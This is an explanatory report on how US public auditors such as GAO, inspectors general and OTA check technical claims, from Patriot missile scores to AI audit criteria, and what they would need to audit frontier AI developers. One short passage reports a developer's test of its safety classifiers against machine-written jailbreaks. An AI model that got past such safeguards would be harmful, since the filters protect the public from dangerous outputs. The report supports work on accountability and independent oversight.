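# How Public Auditors Verify Technical Claims, and What They Would Need to Check Frontier AI Developers

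## Who the public auditors are and what they are asked to check

A public auditor is a government body that checks the statements of other institutions and reports what it finds to a legislature, the head of an agency or the public. Most of this work concerns money, but auditors in the United States have also checked technical claims for decades. These are statements about what a system does, or how safely it does it, that outsiders cannot check without special access or skill, such as the claim that a missile can tell a warhead from a decoy or that a new airliner is safe to fly. The three bodies that matter most here are the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is the audit agency of Congress; the inspectors general (IGs), who are auditors and investigators inside federal agencies; and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Frontier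 developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish similar claims about the safety of their products, which raises the question of whether a public auditor could check those too.

### Why a technical claim is hard to check

The institution that makes a technical claim usually holds the data behind it, employs the people who can read that data, and has something to lose if the claim is false. Members of Congress complained about this in the early 1960s, when the executive branch was asking them to fund one large scientific program after another. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a Congressional Research Service history, quotes several of them. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963, "We have to take a great deal on faith." Senator Edward Bartlett objected the same year that committees too often took their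 expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it.

People who want outside checks on AI companies now describe much the same problem as Bartlett did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and public products. Assessors with only that access can rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some developers give assessors more access under private contracts, but these developers can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. More disclosure would help only up to a point, because some of the details are confidential for good reasons and most of them need an expert to interpret. The paper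 proposes more auditing, and several of its contributors have a stake in that because they work for organizations that assess AI models.

### The three bodies

Congress created GAO in 1921. Its staff at first checked financial vouchers and now examine almost everything the federal government does. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term. Under a 1980 law, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates, the president nominates someone, and the Senate decides whether to confirm. But in November 2026, Republican leaders skipped the commission and went straight to a hearing on the president's choice, Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office (Krawzak, 2026, *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*). A Senate committee has since advanced the nomination (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by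 committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*), but as of December 1 the full Senate had not voted. Orice Williams Brown has been acting head since the last term ended in December 2025.

Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027*, told a House subcommittee that GAO spends 95 percent or more of its resources on congressional requests and legal mandates. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists 538 requests that year, from 90 percent of the full committees of Congress. GAO therefore seldom examines a technical claim unless a committee asks it to or a statute requires it. It usually produces a public report with recommendations, but its staff also testify at hearings, write legal opinions and rule on disputes over government contracts.

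An inspector general works inside the agency being audited. Congress set up one of the first in 1976, at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement there and weak audit units that had failed to deal with it. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to 12 departments and large agencies. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to end "the inherent conflict of interest" it saw in having auditors answer to the manager whose programs they audit. An inspector general therefore reports to both the head of the agency and Congress.

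There were 70 of these offices in July 2026, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the 33 at departments and larger agencies. At 30 smaller bodies the agency head makes the appointment, which means that the person under scrutiny has picked the scrutineer. Separate statutes govern the other seven, and one of those seven watches over GAO. Congress can require an IG to look into something, and members or the president can ask. An IG can also open a review without anyone's request, on the strength of a tip or a worry, and tips are plentiful: the offices processed about 825,000 hotline complaints in fiscal year 2025, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. (CIGIE is the council that coordinates the IGs.)

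Congress eventually answered Bartlett and Miller by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 placed it in the legislative branch under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and the board appointed a director for up to six years. A committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study. In practice most requests came jointly from a chair and the senior member of the other party. A full study took one to two years. The staff drafted it with help from contractors and a panel of outside experts and interested parties, and the board had to authorize its release. Unlike GAO's reports, OTA's set out the technical facts and the choices open to Congress without recommending a particular policy. *The OTA Legacy*, the agency's own retrospective, instead contrasts GAO's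 work, which mainly evaluated programs already under way, with OTA's deeper and more technical analysis of questions still ahead of Congress. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its analysts had to work from other people's measurements.

The Office of Technology Assessment closed on September 29, 1995, after Congress withdrew its funding. Congress never repealed the statute that created the office, and could in principle revive it with an appropriation and a new board.

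The three differ greatly in size.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 3,353 full-time equivalents (fiscal 2026) | $903 million (fiscal 2026) | 671 products and 46 testimonies in fiscal 2025 | Brown; GAO |
| All IG offices together | About 13,800 (fiscal 2025) | About $3.9 billion, without the intelligence agencies' IGs | 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports and 15,916 closed investigations in fiscal 2025 | CIGIE |
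| OTA | About 200 near its closure | $21.3 million (fiscal 1995), or $33.4 million in 2019 prices | About 750 products over its lifetime | Office of Technology Assessment; Congressional Research Service |

The higher figure for OTA's staff includes professionals whom the office hired temporarily for a particular study. Congress capped OTA at 143 "staff employees" from 1985 on. GAO is shrinking, and Brown's budget request for fiscal 2027 would pay for 3,210 full-time equivalents, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

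### Audit, evaluation, investigation and technology assessment

People use these four words loosely, and in AI policy they often use "audit" for all of them. The words describe different jobs, and an institution that is good at one may be unable to do another.

An auditor reports how far the facts meet a standard fixed in advance, which auditors call the criteria. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, a technical specification or an agency's own policy. Without them, the auditor can describe what happened but has no basis for calling it a failure. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), commonly called the Yellow Book, sets the rules for audits by GAO and the IGs. Its latest revision applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025.

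Engineers and AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a measurement, in which someone runs the system under known conditions and records what it does. The IGs use the same word for a review of one part of a program or of a single facility, so an IG's evaluation of an AI program might not involve testing any model. They carry out these reviews under a separate and somewhat different set of standards.

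Investigators look for misconduct by a particular person or firm, and their cases can end in court. In a fiscal 2025 case involving technical claims, the Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated a helicopter company that had deceived the federal aviation regulator and the crash investigation board. A court convicted the company and its executive officer of offenses that included fraud over unapproved aircraft parts, whose failure had caused serious injury or death, and sentenced the executive to 34 years in prison. The investigators had to establish whether people had lied, which is a narrower question than whether a fleet is safe and requires stronger proof.

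Technology assessment is forward-looking. The 1972 act told OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which is still about as close as the field has to an official definition. GAO continued the work after OTA closed. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, and issued eight more assessments in fiscal 2025, including one on the environmental and human effects of generative AI.

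Suppose a contractor tells the Pentagon that its new radar can pick out a warhead among decoys. Engineers who fly test targets past the radar and count how often it finds the warhead are evaluating it. An auditor compares their results with the requirement in the contract and asks whether the radar could have failed the test. If an employee reports that somebody deleted the unfavorable results, investigators look into it. A senator who wants to know whether any radar of this kind will cope with the decoys of fifteen years from now needs a technology assessment, because no test can answer that question.

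Brundage and colleagues propose a definition of "frontier AI auditing" that includes more than one of these jobs. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. A body that did all of this would need people who can run tests as well as people who can read minutes and interview staff.

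### What frontier developers claim

The safety claims of AI developers fall into roughly three kinds, and each needs a different mix of the work just described.

Some claims concern what a model can do, above all whether it could seriously help someone plan an attack. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a web browser and other software for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. To check a statement like that, an outsider has to test the model, or at least review the company's tests closely enough to judge whether the testers tried hard, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

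Other claims concern how well the safeguards work. In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. It ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and reported that the filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Checking this claim also requires evaluation, but the tester has to act as an attacker. The percentage means little unless the tester knows how those prompts compare with what a determined person would write.

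The last kind of claim is about conduct. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models, and a developer that has one will eventually say whether it followed it. In October 2024, after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance in some tests. It judged the added risk to be minimal. The admission counts in Anthropic's favor, since the company had little to gain by making it, but Anthropic chose which lapses to list and decided how much they mattered. This kind of claim is the closest of the three to ordinary audit work, because the framework contains the criteria and the evidence is in dated records, meeting notes and the memories of staff. An auditor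 who checks only for compliance will not find out whether the framework was strict enough.

### Public programs and private companies

Most of the technical claims that GAO, the IGs and OTA examined came from the government itself or from contractors it was paying. Their mandates reflect this. GAO audits federal spending and programs. An IG can investigate its own agency's employees, contractors and grantees. OTA could study any technology, but its statutory right to information and help applied to executive agencies in particular.

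A frontier developer is a private firm that trains its models mainly with investors' and customers' money. When it sells a model to a federal agency, it becomes a contractor for that sale, which may give an auditor some access. But the decisions that matter most for safety are made earlier, inside the company, which has no IG, and they often concern models that no agency has bought. Brundage and colleagues would fill this gap with private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments to have the technical expertise and speed. Public auditors' past work can help show whether that doubt is justified.

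Congress has occasionally extended inspector general (IG) oversight beyond ordinary federal agencies. Amtrak, the passenger railroad, is organized as a company and has an IG. A 2014 law authorized the Department of Transportation's IG to oversee the non-federal authority that runs Washington's two main airports, although the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether that oversight lasted beyond fiscal 2015. Neither organization closely resembles an AI developer, since Amtrak depends on federal subsidy and the airport authority is a public body.

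## Turning a claim into something evidence can settle

Before auditors can check a technical claim, they have to restate it as questions that evidence can answer. *Chapter 7* of the Yellow Book's 2007 edition, which covers field work in performance audits, describes audit objectives as "questions about the program" that auditors answer by comparing evidence with criteria. Auditors also set the scope, meaning the records, places and period they will examine, and choose methods that should produce good enough evidence. The claim that a missile defense worked in a war might become three questions: how many incoming warheads did it try to destroy, how many did it destroy, and what evidence supports those counts?

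### What makes a finding

A full finding has four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. The condition is what the auditors found, the cause explains why it differs from the criteria, and the effect is the harm or risk that results. Suppose a contract requires a radar to find nine warheads in ten, and it finds six in ten in the acceptance test. The contract supplies the criteria and the test result is the condition, but the auditors would still need to learn why the radar fell short and what would happen if the Army fielded it. Some audits stop at the condition because Congress asked only whether the system met its requirement.

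The evidence has to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it bears on the question, measures what the auditors think it measures, and is reliable. A large amount of evidence does not make up for poor quality. Auditors generally trust what they have observed themselves over what they hear second-hand, documents over word of mouth, and a witness with direct knowledge and no stake in the answer over one who has a stake. They need only enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it.

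### The Patriot's falling score

GAO applied these rules to the Patriot missile in 1992. Raytheon had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and the company and the US Army later adapted it to intercept short-range missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq launched about 80 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot crews engaged about 44 of them, firing one or more Patriots at each. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon factory and announced, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" Nineteen months later, both the company and the Army had substantially lowered their claims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

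Three sources record the decline: a review by a panel of physicists, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999); the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*; and *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), the testimony GAO's director for Army issues gave to that committee.

| Date | Official claim | Source |
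|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96 percent success | Sullivan and colleagues |
| May 1991 | 69 percent success | Sullivan and colleagues |
| February 1992 | About 70 percent success (over 80 in Saudi Arabia, over 50 in Israel) | Davis |
| April 1992 | 59 percent success (70 in Saudi Arabia, 40 in Israel), including Scuds hit but not destroyed | Sullivan and colleagues; House Committee on Government Operations |
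| April 1992 | Up to 52 percent of Scuds destroyed | House Committee on Government Operations |
| April 1992 | 25 percent of warheads destroyed, with high confidence | House Committee on Government Operations |

For about 44 engagements, the three claims of April 1992 amount to roughly 26 successes, 23 destroyed Scuds, and 11 warheads the Army was confident it had destroyed. All three were official at the same time, so anyone who asked for the success rate could have received any of them.

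The criteria for success were also unsettled. In the February 1992 briefing, the Army's project manager counted an engagement as a success if the Patriot destroyed the warhead, disabled it, or pushed it off course so that it landed outside the protected area. Project officials told GAO that an Israeli assessment had counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. A warhead that was pushed off course and exploded outside the protected area could therefore be scored as a success under the first definition and a failure under the second.

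GAO first traced the 70 percent figure to the two documents the Army had cited for it. One was a spreadsheet an officer had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf and offices at home. In several places it showed Patriot operators destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles, and some entries had no supporting records. The officer was not surprised to hear this. He had made the spreadsheet to keep himself and his colleagues up to date and had never meant anyone to use it as an analysis.

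The other document was a draft report on ground damage by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. It covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, although the project manager had cited it for all of them. Its evidence came from one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after someone had filled the crater and removed the debris. A photograph that supposedly showed a disabled Scud warhead was really of a fuel tank. Davis told the committee that the documents did not support the project manager's assessment. He did not offer a better number, because GAO had not examined the Patriot's performance independently.

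### One kill, several links

*Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), by an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, breaks the claim down differently. It takes the Army's own list of what had to happen before a warhead counted as destroyed and assesses the evidence for each step. The table gives the main steps, with some of GAO's findings added.

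| What had to happen | What the Army relied on | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq launched a Scud and it arrived | Launch data from Space Command and Army intelligence | Very good, with a couple of exceptions |
| The Patriot system tracked the warhead | Computer records and unit reports | Scuds broke up in flight, so the system may have been tracking debris |
| Crews fired Patriots at it | Computer records, video and unit reports | The Army's detailed analysis accounted for about 86 percent of the Patriots fired |
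| A Patriot intercepted the warhead | A "probable kill" signal, video and eyewitnesses | The signal could not show that the Patriot had hit or disabled anything |
| The warhead did no damage on the ground | Site inspections, photographs, unit and press reports | Nobody searched many of the likely impact areas |

The Army had evidence for every step in only about a third of the kills it claimed. Hildreth could find only one kill with credible evidence for every step. Checking each step is slower than arguing about the headline figure, but it shows where the evidence is weak. The Army could easily prove that Scuds had arrived and that Patriots had been launched at them, but it had only thin evidence of what happened when they met.

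By September 1992 the Army had dropped the spreadsheet and redone its analysis. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the new version, covering only the engagements in which the Army had "high confidence" that it had destroyed or disabled a Scud. It was sensible to check these because a claim that fails on its best cases is unlikely to do better on the rest. The deputy project manager explained that "high confidence" meant the Army was surer of these results than of the others, but not absolutely sure.

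GAO judged the evidence strong for about 4 of the 11 engagements. This evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing that the Scud had slowed dramatically and left debris in the air after the intercept. The other seven had computer data showing an intercept and reports of no damage on the ground. GAO did not accept this as proof because the program's chief engineer had said that the system would record a kill even if a Patriot detonated at up to six times the required distance from its target, where it had little or no chance of destroying the warhead.

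The two groups make up 9 and 16 percent of all engagements. The published GAO summary is inconsistent about the 9 percent, giving it once as a share of Patriot launches and once as a share of engagements. With about 158 missiles fired, the difference is large. The count of four that Sullivan and colleagues took from the full report is consistent with a share of engagements.

Even the strong evidence could appear without an intercept. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up on the way down, and some of their warheads were duds or only partly burned. The House committee noted that the Army would have cited the same signs as crucial evidence of a kill if a Patriot had been nearby. Any sign of success raises the question of how often it would appear if the system had done nothing.

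In the Yellow Book's terms, the criteria were the Army's definition of a destroyed warhead, and the condition was that there was strong evidence for about four destroyed warheads. The cause was mostly missing data. Crews did not routinely run recording devices, apparently because the Army worried that the devices might make the system malfunction, so an operator who wanted a record had to press a button for a printout during an attack. As for the effect, Hildreth pointed out that war plans would assume a certain level of protection from the Patriot, and that soldiers' lives could depend on that assumption.

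### Why "not shown" differs from "false"

GAO subtitled its September report "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed". It did not conclude that the Patriot had hit only four Scuds. The true number could have been higher, or lower if some of the strong cases were mistaken. Hildreth also wrote that the Army might yet show its claims to be correct. He criticized the Army's scoring for forcing every engagement into a category that left no room for doubt, and suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". The Army scored two engagements as unknown in its revised study.

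An auditor who cannot determine whether a claim is true can sometimes still show that nobody had enough evidence to know it was. In March 1991, nobody had the data to establish a 96 percent success rate for the Patriot, however well it had actually performed. The House committee went further, writing that the wartime claims of success had been false and that the Patriot had a "high failure rate". The GAO evidence is stronger support for the charge of unjustified certainty than for any particular failure rate.

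The committee's senior Republican then asked GAO to examine the opposite claim. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, had studied television footage of the engagements and found no sign that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the footage was not reliable enough to determine how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed, so Postol's claim was "not shown" either. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and two objects could move up to 70 meters relative to each other between frames. A single camera could not show depth, and broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together.

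Sullivan and colleagues later reviewed the same objections and found them largely unconvincing. They agreed that nobody could measure the exact distance of a miss from the footage, but it was possible to work out a minimum. A Scud at typical intercept height moved about 70 meters between frames. The Patriot could have exploded at any moment in that interval, so the uncertainty was at most one frame's travel. Postol and his colleague George Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap on the screen was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Subtracting one frame's travel for the uncertainty leaves a miss of at least two, or about 140 meters at that height, far more than the roughly 5 to 10 meters within which a Patriot had to explode to destroy a warhead.

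The physicists have the stronger argument, and the way GAO framed its question may explain part of the difference. Its stated objective was to determine whether the videos could "conclusively prove" that the Patriot had hit nothing, which is a very high bar. It would have been more useful to ask whether the videos set an upper limit on the success rate. GAO also did no technical review of the videos. It relied on outside experts, and the people it interviewed included Army officials and members of the industry that built and tested the Patriot. An auditor can conclude "not shown" because evidence is missing, or because the auditor has set aside evidence that a better-qualified reader could have used.

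The absence of evidence can also mislead in the other direction. The Ballistic Research Laboratory had assumed that a Patriot destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage on the ground. Some units had never looked for damage, but the Army counted the Scuds as destroyed. OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent and biological harm also rested on an absence of evidence, but the company applied its stricter safeguards anyway.

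### Manufacturers' claims after the air war

The Patriot reviews dealt with one weapon and one kind of success. GAO later evaluated the aircraft, bombs, cruise missiles and sensors used in the 43-day air campaign against Iraq. Two members of Congress had specifically asked how accurate the contractors' claims were. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the unclassified version of a report from the previous year, includes a table comparing manufacturers' statements about their products with GAO's findings.

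The Defense Department, the Air Force and the main contractor had reported that 80 percent of the bombs from the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO put the rate at between 41 and 60 percent, which it still considered highly effective. It reviewed the reported hits one at a time and listed those that lacked corroboration or conflicted with other data, including remarks on the aircraft's own video. It also counted the failures that had kept F-117s from dropping bombs. A hit rate per bomb dropped leaves out these failures, which would matter to a commander who needs the target destroyed.

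The figure for the Tomahawk cruise missile was misleading in another way. The Defense Department initially reported that 98 percent of launches succeeded, but a successful launch only means that the missile took off properly. GAO said the figure did not accurately reflect the system's effectiveness. An auditor has to notice when a company reports something easy to measure and its audience takes it to mean something more important.

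Contractors and the department had also claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. GAO found that the campaign had not demonstrated this. Aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target they destroyed. The average for guided bombs ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons across target categories. Commanders may order another strike when they are unsure whether the last one worked, so these figures do not prove that a single bomb could never have been enough. GAO was therefore right to conclude only that the claim had not been demonstrated.

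GAO's summary of *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) called many of the postwar claims "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable". A claim that conflicts with the data needs to be corrected, while an unverifiable one may only require better records next time. An auditor who reported both only as "unsupported" would hide that difference.

*GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked the evaluation's unclassified 1996 summary, arguing that it gave the impression that stealth aircraft and precision weapons had performed no better than older, cheaper ones. GAO had indeed written that it was inappropriate to call the more expensive aircraft generally more capable. That conclusion is harder to defend than the finding about F-117 hits, because different aircraft flew different missions against different targets, and GAO itself warned that the campaign's unusual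 conditions limited its lessons. An auditor's findings are easier to defend when they come from checking a stated number against records than from ranking whole systems. GAO also said that some weapons might have performed better than any before them, even though it could not verify the claims made about them.

### A common scale for unfinished technology

Both Gulf War reviews came after the weapons had been in combat. Congress usually has to decide earlier, when a contractor says a technology is ready to go into a new weapon but nobody has used it yet. "Ready" is a vague word, but technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed, define it by what engineers have demonstrated and in what setting.

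At level 1, researchers have only observed the basic principles. By level 4 they have the components working together in a laboratory, and by level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in a realistic environment. Level 7 requires a prototype to work in operational conditions, such as aboard an aircraft. At level 9, the finished system has worked on real missions. The scale lets an auditor compare the maturity of an engine, a sensor and software without being able to design any of them.

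When GAO published *Best Practices* in 1999, the Pentagon planned to raise its investment in new weapons to about $60 billion in fiscal 2001, 40 percent more than in 1997. The department expected the new weapons to be better and cheaper and to take half as long to develop. GAO concluded that it would not get these results with its traditional management approach. GAO had studied how leading commercial firms developed products and found that one of the main reasons for their success was that they matured new technology before including it in a product. An auditor could therefore check a technology's readiness at the start of a program, while there was still time to change the plan.

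GAO has since turned this kind of check into a procedure. Its *TRA Guide* (TRA stands for technology readiness assessment) sets out five steps for an assessment and lists the information needed to demonstrate each readiness level, for hardware and for software. The list matters more than the level number because a manager who claims that a technology is at level 7 has to produce the record of a prototype working in operational conditions, and the auditor can ask to see it.

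The scale is much less useful for judging safety, because it measures how realistic the demonstrations have been. A chatbot that millions of people already use would rate at or near the top even if it gave dangerous answers. Auditors need criteria for harm as well as maturity to assess a developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release.

### Criteria for AI systems

Public auditors have begun to write criteria for AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework for federal agencies and other organizations, built around governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO developed it after holding a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits. It lists practices for organizations to follow, questions for auditors to ask, and procedures for checking the answers. GAO intends it to cover a system from design through monitoring in use.

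Under the governance principle, for example, an organization should set clear goals for its AI system and consult a range of people about them. An auditor can check this by reading documents and interviewing staff, but someone still has to decide what the goals should be. The framework could help an auditor ask whether Anthropic had defined how it would measure its classifiers and had monitored them after release, but it does not settle whether a 4.4 percent jailbreak success rate is low enough.

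The Dutch national auditor has gone further and applied its criteria to particular systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) studied how the central government used algorithms and found that the more complex ones needed better scrutiny and quality control. It also rejected a common excuse, concluding that an algorithm "does not have to be a black box", and offered a framework for auditing algorithms that covered ethics as well. The government had no set of basic requirements, so the court wrote one in consultation with many government organizations. This made it harder for an agency to claim later that it did not know the standard.

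The Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to choose the nine algorithms it examined in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Some were simple aids, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions partly on their own. Six of the nine failed to meet the basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The result cannot be used to estimate the failure rate of Dutch government algorithms in general, because the court did not choose the nine at random.

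A failed requirement does not always mean that an agency should stop using the algorithm. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, and the court found that this carried risks too, because staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A full finding on an AI system would have to include what people would do without it.

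An auditor can apply criteria only to systems it knows about. In October 2024 the court reported that the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems but had not properly assessed around half of them for dangers, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5 percent of the systems were in the official register of algorithms.

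## Getting the records

GAO could show the flaws in the Patriot claims because its staff had read the Army's spreadsheet and the draft report on ground damage. Such work depends on access authority, the legal right to examine records, sites or systems and to interview people. GAO has its broadest rights over federal agencies, while the inspectors general can also subpoena private companies. Neither can inspect a company just because its products might be dangerous.

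### What GAO can demand from an agency

GAO's main right of access comes from section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*. Every agency must give the Comptroller General the information that office requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organization and financial transactions. GAO may inspect the agency's records to get it. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, GAO can escalate in four steps:

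1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority for the inspection and the reason for it.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it.
3. If GAO still cannot see the record, the Comptroller General may file a report with the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
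4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish anyone who disobeys its order for contempt.

At least 40 days therefore pass between the letter and a lawsuit, and the lawsuit itself can take much longer.

The president or the budget director can block the suit during the second 20-day period by certifying both that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". They have to sign the certificate themselves and explain it fully. GAO also cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that certain other statutes keep from it.

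GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency's head must, and its staff face the same penalties for leaking them. This would matter to a company whose trade secrets are in an agency's files. But the section of law that sets these rules does not allow anyone to withhold information from Congress, so the company would also have to trust congressional committees with its secrets.

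The next section of the code, 717, lets GAO evaluate any program or activity "the Government carries out". GAO can begin an evaluation on its own initiative, when either house of Congress orders one, or when a committee with jurisdiction requests one. Government activities include a department's decision to buy an AI model and a regulator's decision to approve one, but not the tests a private developer runs before releasing a model.

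### Whether GAO can go to court

GAO first sued the executive branch for records in 2002, as Government Executive reported in *Judge dismisses GAO lawsuit against Cheney task force* (2002). GAO wanted to know which business executives had met with the task force, led by Vice President Dick Cheney, that drew up the Bush administration's energy policy. Some were from Enron, an energy company that had since collapsed. GAO filed the suit in February, and a federal judge dismissed it in December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*.

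Judge John Bates ruled that the Comptroller General, David Walker, lacked standing because he had not suffered the personal, concrete injury that the Constitution requires before a federal court can hear a case. Bates therefore did not decide whether GAO was entitled to the records. He also noted that neither house of Congress, nor any committee, had subpoenaed the information or authorized the suit. GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal. The Congressional Research Service warned that the decision could significantly reduce GAO's leverage over the executive branch. An agency that refused a request could now hope that a GAO lawsuit would fail.

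Congress responded in January 2017 by adding a paragraph to section 716. It authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records the job requires, "including through the bringing of civil actions", and requires courts to recognize this authority until Congress repeals it. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Access to certain information*, states that no provision of the Social Security Act limits GAO's access to records, which removes one possible excuse for refusing.

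The 2017 law gives GAO clearer permission to sue than it had in 2002, which deals with Bates's point about authorization. It may not deal with his point about injury, because Congress cannot waive a constitutional requirement by statute. GAO's lawyers could argue that Congress is injured when it loses information and has now formally sent GAO to recover it, but a judge might still refuse to hear the case.

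### Opening a contractor's books

GAO can subpoena people and companies outside the government, but only for records that it already has a right to see "by law or by agreement". If they refuse, GAO can ask a court to order them to comply.

The usual agreement is a clause in a federal contract. When the drug company Merck sold medicines to the government in 1973, federal law required its contracts to let the Comptroller General examine any "directly pertinent" records until three years after the final payment. Merck and GAO disagreed about which records that covered, and the Supreme Court decided the question in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1983).

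Merck had four fixed-price contracts, three with the Defense Supply Agency and one with the Veterans Administration, for standard medicines that it also sold to the public in large quantities. The prices came from Merck's catalog or from competition. The Supreme Court noted that the contracting officers had neither negotiated over them nor asked for cost data. GAO still wanted to see Merck's costs. Merck replied that even its direct costs were not directly pertinent to these contracts, and that GAO wanted the information for a purpose Congress had not authorized.

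The case depended on how to interpret the statute's phrase "directly pertain to and involve transactions relating to the contract". The Supreme Court upheld a lower court's compromise, which let GAO examine records of direct costs but not of indirect costs such as research, marketing and general administration. A dissenting judge in the lower court had objected that this made the records GAO did receive much less useful. His objection was reasonable, because a drug company may spend far more on research than on making the pills, and a buyer who sees only the manufacturing cost cannot tell whether the price is fair.

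An AI developer that sells an agency an ordinary subscription is in much the same position as Merck. GAO could probably find out what it cost the developer to serve that agency. But the developer tested the model before release as part of its general research, for all its customers, so GAO would struggle to show that the records of those tests directly pertain to one contract. GAO would have a better case if the contract made particular safety tests a condition of the sale, because the test records would then show whether the company had delivered what it promised. The agency would have to ask for that condition before signing.

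GAO might find it easier to sue a company than a vice president. Bates stressed that courts had historically stayed out of disputes between Congress and the executive over their powers. A dispute over a contract clause is more ordinary, and in the Merck case the courts decided which records GAO could see.

Congress can also require recipients of federal money to give auditors wider access. A pandemic-aid law in the U.S. Code lets GAO copy records, interview the staff of contractors and grantees, and inspect facilities. It also covers private entities that received the aid. A safety auditor would need all of these powers, including interviews, because test logs rarely record why an engineer stopped a test early. The law would not cover a developer that had taken no such aid.

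### What inspectors general can demand

An inspector general (IG) can subpoena a company's records even without a contract clause granting access. Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code covers documents, data "in any medium" and physical objects, as long as they are necessary for the office's work. That wording is broad enough to include an AI developer's test logs and internal messages. A federal court can enforce the subpoena. Courts have upheld these subpoenas even when the IG was cooperating with criminal prosecutors, according to a legal analysis posted by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees.

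The main limit is that the IG's work has to concern a particular agency. If a department uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits and its IG suspects that the vendor hid a known fault, the vendor's test results would clearly be necessary for the review. An IG would have a much weaker case for a subpoena to find out whether a newly released model could help someone build a weapon, if no agency program were involved.

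An inspector general (IG) has a right of timely access to all of its agency's records that relate to the agency's programs, and does not use subpoenas to get them. This right applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions the IG and limits access.

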